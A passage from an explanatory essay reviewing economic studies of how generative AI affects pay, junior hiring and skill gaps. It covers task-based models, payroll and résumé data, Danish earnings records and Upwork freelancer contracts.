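Narrowing the gap in performance does not necessarily narrow the gap in pay or careers, because those also depend on whom employers hire and how they assign work. In most experiments with AI tools, researchers rather than employers choose the participants and assign the tasks.

### Juniors and seniors do different work

Lichtinger objects that the experiments give everyone the same task. In a law firm, a first-year associate drafts memos, while a partner deals with clients and works out legal strategy. If both wrote a memo with AI in an experiment, the associate might gain more. But a partner who can get an adequate memo from AI may not hire an associate, a decision the experiment can't measure.

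Jobs can disappear even if AI only helps people. Suppose a firm needs 100 memos a week and each associate writes 5, so it employs 20 associates. If AI lets each of them write 10, the firm needs only 10 associates. But if cheaper memos attract so many clients that the firm needs 250 memos a week, it will employ 25. An experiment on memo-writing would give the same result whether the firm cut jobs or added them.

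The objection assumes that AI can take over juniors' tasks more easily than seniors'. Yet *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a study of job advertisements, found that senior jobs were more exposed to AI on average than junior ones. This doesn't settle whether the assumption is right, because "exposed" can mean that AI helps a person do a task or that it replaces the person. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used records of how people use Claude and found that they more often had it do the work outright on tasks typical of junior occupations, and more often worked with it on tasks typical of senior ones.

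### Whether a tool takes the hard or the easy part

A tool's effect on pay may depend on which part of a job it takes over. Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* models a job as a bundle of tasks, and anyone who holds the job must be able to do every task that machines haven't taken over. Suppose 100 people can do the easy part of a job but only 20 of them can do the hard part. If a machine takes over the hard part, all 100 can do the job, so employment rises and pay falls. If it takes over the easy part, only the work that few people can do is left, so the model predicts that pay will rise and employment will fall, relative to other jobs.

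Autor and Thompson compare two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping but kept the harder work of solving problems and making decisions. Inventory clerks lost some of their harder tasks, such as calculating prices, but still counted stock and filled shelves. The pay figures are hourly and adjusted for inflation.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
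| Accounting clerks employed in the US | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Their typical pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks employed in the US | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Their typical pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Autor and Thompson found that, across 303 occupations, pay tended to rise and employment to fall where the tasks that disappeared between 1977 and 2018 were the less expert ones. They measured the expertise a task needs by how rare and specialised the words in its official description are. The pay of accounting clerks fits this pattern. Inventory clerks earned about 9% more than accounting clerks in 1980, but by 2018 accounting clerks earned 46% more.

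Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employment may have fallen because each accounting clerk got more done and employers needed fewer of them, not because fewer people were qualified. The difference matters to someone hoping to enter the profession, because more training would help only if the cause was a shortage of qualified people.

The data end before generative AI. If the model also applies to it, an assistant that supplies the hard part of a job, as the call-centre assistant seems to have done, should let more people do the job and lower the pay of those who were already good at it. The skill gap and the pay gap would then both narrow.

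### Tools that advise and tools that work alone

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) model a firm in which less knowledgeable people do the routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable colleagues. Giving advice takes time, which limits how many people each expert can support.

Suppose each novice meets 10 problems a week, solves 4 and passes the other 6 to an expert. The expert can solve 9 out of 10 of the problems novices meet and has time for 60 questions a week, so can support 10 novices. Together they solve 90 of the 100 problems that come up each week. Now suppose the firm gets an AI that can solve 7 out of 10.

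If the AI can only give advice, a novice who asks it can solve 7 problems instead of 4 without the expert's help. The novice becomes more productive and the expert is less needed. If the AI can also do the work alone, the firm can run many copies of it. Each copy passes on only 3 problems out of 10, so the expert can support 20 copies, and together they solve 180 problems. The expert becomes twice as productive, while the novices have to compete with the copies for work.

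The full model, in which wages adjust to supply and demand, gives a similar result. The least knowledgeable people do best with AI that only advises, and the most knowledgeable do best with AI that can work alone. A government that restricted AI to giving advice would therefore reduce inequality, but it would also reduce total output.

But AI that works alone can also benefit the least knowledgeable people if it is good enough, partly because it can then advise them cheaply. The most knowledgeable people would lose from AI that knew as much as they do.

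Ide and Talamàs use this distinction to explain why the evidence seems contradictory. In most experiments that found convergence, people used AI as an adviser, whereas a firm deciding whether to hire may see AI as a substitute for a junior employee. If they are right, experiments with chat assistants are a poor guide to the effects of agents that can do whole tasks.

### A forecast in which AI makes work simpler

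Althoff and Reichardt (2026) try to estimate the size of these effects in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*. In their model, AI can make people faster at a task, take the task over, or simplify it so that it needs less skill. They used a survey that has followed Americans since 1979 to estimate how skills affect pay, and used language models to rate what AI could do to each task.

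With moderate AI progress, the model predicts that the ratio of high wages (the 90th percentile) to low wages (the 10th) will fall by 24%, while average wages rise by 28%. Almost all the predicted fall in inequality comes from simplification, which lets less skilled people compete for jobs they couldn't do before. Faster work and automation raise average wages but have little effect on inequality.

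These predictions assume that everyone uses AI. Less skilled workers have been slower to adopt it, and when Althoff and Reichardt accounted for this, the wage ratio fell by 15% instead of 24%, and the rise in average wages shrank to 0.3%. In the model, simplification also slows learning, because people build skills by doing tasks that challenge them.

The forecast depends heavily on the language models' ratings and on the assumption that labour markets are perfectly competitive. Lichtinger describes a simpler model, built with Hosseini, in which the outcome is less clear. The predicted productivity gains are larger in highly paid occupations, which widens pay gaps, but lower barriers to entering those occupations narrow them.

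### Fewer juniors at firms that adopt AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger studied what happens to junior jobs when firms adopt AI. The May 2026 version of their paper uses online résumés from 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms between 2015 and 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, which was 3.7% of the firms and about 16% of the jobs.

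Junior employment followed the same trend at adopters and other firms until the end of 2022. Within six quarters, it had fallen about 9% at adopters relative to other firms. Senior employment had grown faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so. The decline in junior employment came mostly from reduced hiring, and adopters did not dismiss more juniors.

The main rival explanation is that these firms cut back for other reasons. Interest rates rose sharply from March 2022, and many technology firms had overhired during the pandemic. Hosseini and Lichtinger compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which removes any shock that affects both equally, and still found a fall of about 9%. Allowing for different trends in each industry didn't change this. They also found no sign that junior jobs at adopters had been unusually sensitive to earlier unexpected changes in interest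 rates.

Junior employment began to fall within months of ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon. If so, and if firms expected too much of AI, the fall could be temporary. But the early timing could also mean that the fall had another cause.

When the researchers instead measured time from each firm's first advertisement for AI specialists, junior employment was 8% lower after eight quarters, with no significant decline beforehand. This makes a single shock in early 2023 a less likely explanation. But firms may have placed these advertisements as part of a wider reorganisation that would have reduced junior hiring anyway.

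### Young Americans in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP on a sample of 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, where the August 2026 update ends, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), up from a 15% shortfall in the data to July 2025.

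Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by 4%. As in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study, the shortfall among younger workers came from less hiring. Base pay hardly changed, though the records exclude bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay in some of these jobs.

The researchers then checked how much of the difference other features of the occupations could explain. This table compares people aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using a slightly different sample.

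| Adjusted for | Difference in employment growth, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the difference, but the measure predates 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 rate rises affected office jobs. The result also holds without computer occupations or technology firms, so excess hiring in technology can't be the whole explanation.

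Education matters much more. Adjusting for it halves the difference, and what remains is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen point out that AI may be best at the kind of knowledge taught in courses. In that case, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. But recent graduates may also have had other problems, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, and the data can't separate those from the effect of AI.

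Exposed jobs also did unusually well early in the pandemic, so some decline was likely. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs, and it has since fallen by about 30. The end of the boom could explain about 13 points of that fall, but not the remaining 17 or so.

A more serious problem is that the pattern is much weaker in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll records but only 2.2 points in the government's large American Community Survey. The smaller difference could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where both show a difference of more than 20 points. The fall in young people's employment therefore looks real in much office work, but the 19% figure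 probably doesn't apply to the whole economy.

Both American studies compare people by age or seniority, not by ability, so each group includes both talented and mediocre workers. The studies provide evidence that some professions have become harder to enter, but they don't show whether the weaker members of a profession have fallen behind the stronger ones.

More recent job advertisements suggest that the difference between juniors and seniors now comes mainly from growing demand for seniors. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search website, advertisements for senior positions rose by almost 15% between May 2025 and May 2026, while those for entry-level positions rose slightly.

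### Almost no change in Danish pay

The best evidence on earnings comes from Denmark and shows almost no effect. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) combined surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations with official monthly records up to December 2024. They compared changes in earnings and hours between workers who had adopted chatbots and workers who hadn't, and made a similar comparison between workplaces. They ruled out effects larger than 2% in either direction two years after ChatGPT's release.

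*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, an earlier version of the study, reports the same result for heavy users, early adopters and early-career jobs. The result also holds in occupations with flexible pay, so rigid wage agreements can't fully explain it. Humlum and Vestergaard had previously found that men and higher earners used ChatGPT more, but unequal use can't have widened pay gaps much by then because the effects were so small.

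AI had changed work in these occupations even without an effect on earnings. Most employers had introduced chatbots, and many workers had new tasks, such as producing content with AI. A worker who saves time but gets more tasks to fill it may earn the same as before.

The Danish and American results conflict less than they seem to. Comparing workers who already have jobs can't show the effect on people firms never hired, although the comparison of workplaces should capture some of it. The Danish records also stop in December 2024, when the difference in the American government survey was still small. The American payroll data show the shortfall growing for another 18 months. Extending the Danish study to 2026 would show whether the same thing happened there.

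### Do clients still pay for a good reputation?

If AI makes everyone's work similar, clients might choose the cheapest person instead of the best. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, looked for this on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Their data cover 49,610 freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026.

For each quarter, the researchers built a model that predicts how many contracts a freelancer will win from four kinds of information: the freelancer's self-description, education and work history, client ratings, and hourly rate. They calculated how much each kind contributed to the prediction. They then compared how these contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in more exposed work, such as translation, and in less exposed work, such as music production.

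In the most exposed work, the combined contribution of self-description, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8% relative to unexposed work, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. In the last year of data, the fall was 10.1% and the rise was 1.8%.

The 7.8% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The contributions add up to the predicted number of contracts, and demand for the most exposed work fell by about 7%. A profile also shows what kind of work someone does, so if clients ordered fewer translations, being a translator would predict fewer contracts. The contribution of profiles would then fall even if clients still chose between translators in the same way. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the total decline follows from lower demand, but note that the contribution of price rose despite it.

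They therefore also compared freelancers directly. Those with strong profiles, credentials and ratings had won more work before ChatGPT. Their lead over the rest then shrank by 6.2% more in the most exposed categories than in unexposed ones, and by 10.3% more in the last year.

Lower demand could also produce some of this result, because the study measures demand as the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts. Suppose a strong translator goes from 8 contracts to 4 and a weaker one from 2 to 1. Each loses half their work, so clients' relative preference for the stronger one hasn't changed, but the gap between them on the study's scale falls from 1.10 to 0.92.

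The comparison by price is more direct evidence that clients became more price-conscious, but the same problem could affect it because higher-priced freelancers also started with more work. In the last year, their lead shrank by 7.9% more in the most exposed categories. Over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, the difference was only 3.2% and could be due to chance.

UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* attributes the shift to work going to cheaper, less experienced freelancers who use AI to improve. The study has no data on which freelancers used AI, so this is only one possible explanation. Different clients may have come to the site, or clients may have kept difficult projects for regular employees and sent only simple ones to freelancers. The profiles and hourly rates come from March 2026, so they leave out anyone who had closed their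 account by then.

Earlier research supports the idea that experienced freelancers lost some of their advantage. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* reports that freelancers in occupations more exposed to AI had 2% fewer contracts and earned 5% less after AI tools came out in 2022. The losses were larger among experienced freelancers.

### More ways into skilled work, or fewer

The freelance studies suggest that AI is making it easier to compete with established professionals. Raj, Yiu and Seamans studied 312,143 freelancers and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, found that many new people joined a large freelancing site after ChatGPT's release while total earnings and contracts on the site remained steady. Autor and Thompson's model predicts this pattern when a tool takes over the expert part of a job, because more people can then do the work and the existing experts have to share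 it with them.

The studies of firms suggest instead that beginners are finding it harder to get hired. Both findings can be true because freelance clients and employers want different things. A client who needs a translation may not care who produces it if it is good enough. An employer hires a junior partly to do simple work now and partly to become a senior later, and AI can weaken the first of these reasons.

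AI could still open skilled work to juniors inside firms if they took on tasks that seniors used to do. Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for this in job advertisements. At firms that had adopted AI, tasks exposed to AI disappeared from junior jobs faster than at other firms, but tasks typical of senior jobs didn't measurably move into junior ones.

It is unclear what happens to the people these firms don't hire. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, mentions anecdotal reports that some graduates are going to smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. The payroll data cover mostly larger firms, so such a shift would make the fall in young people's employment look larger than it is. But graduates at smaller firms may have less experienced colleagues to learn from.

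Ide argues that AI which replaces entry-level work and makes experts more productive is beneficial as long as the supply of experts doesn't change. But juniors may lose the chance to learn from experts, which would leave fewer experts later. Suppose 100 juniors enter a profession each year and 40 of them become seniors. If firms cut junior hiring by 20% and the same share progress, the profession will eventually gain 32 new seniors a year instead of 40. Firms could avoid the shortage if AI helped the remaining juniors learn faster, but the trial with patent lawyers found no such benefit on average. With fewer seniors available, firms might have to pay them more, and the pay gap between juniors and seniors could grow even if AI had narrowed the gap in the work they produce.
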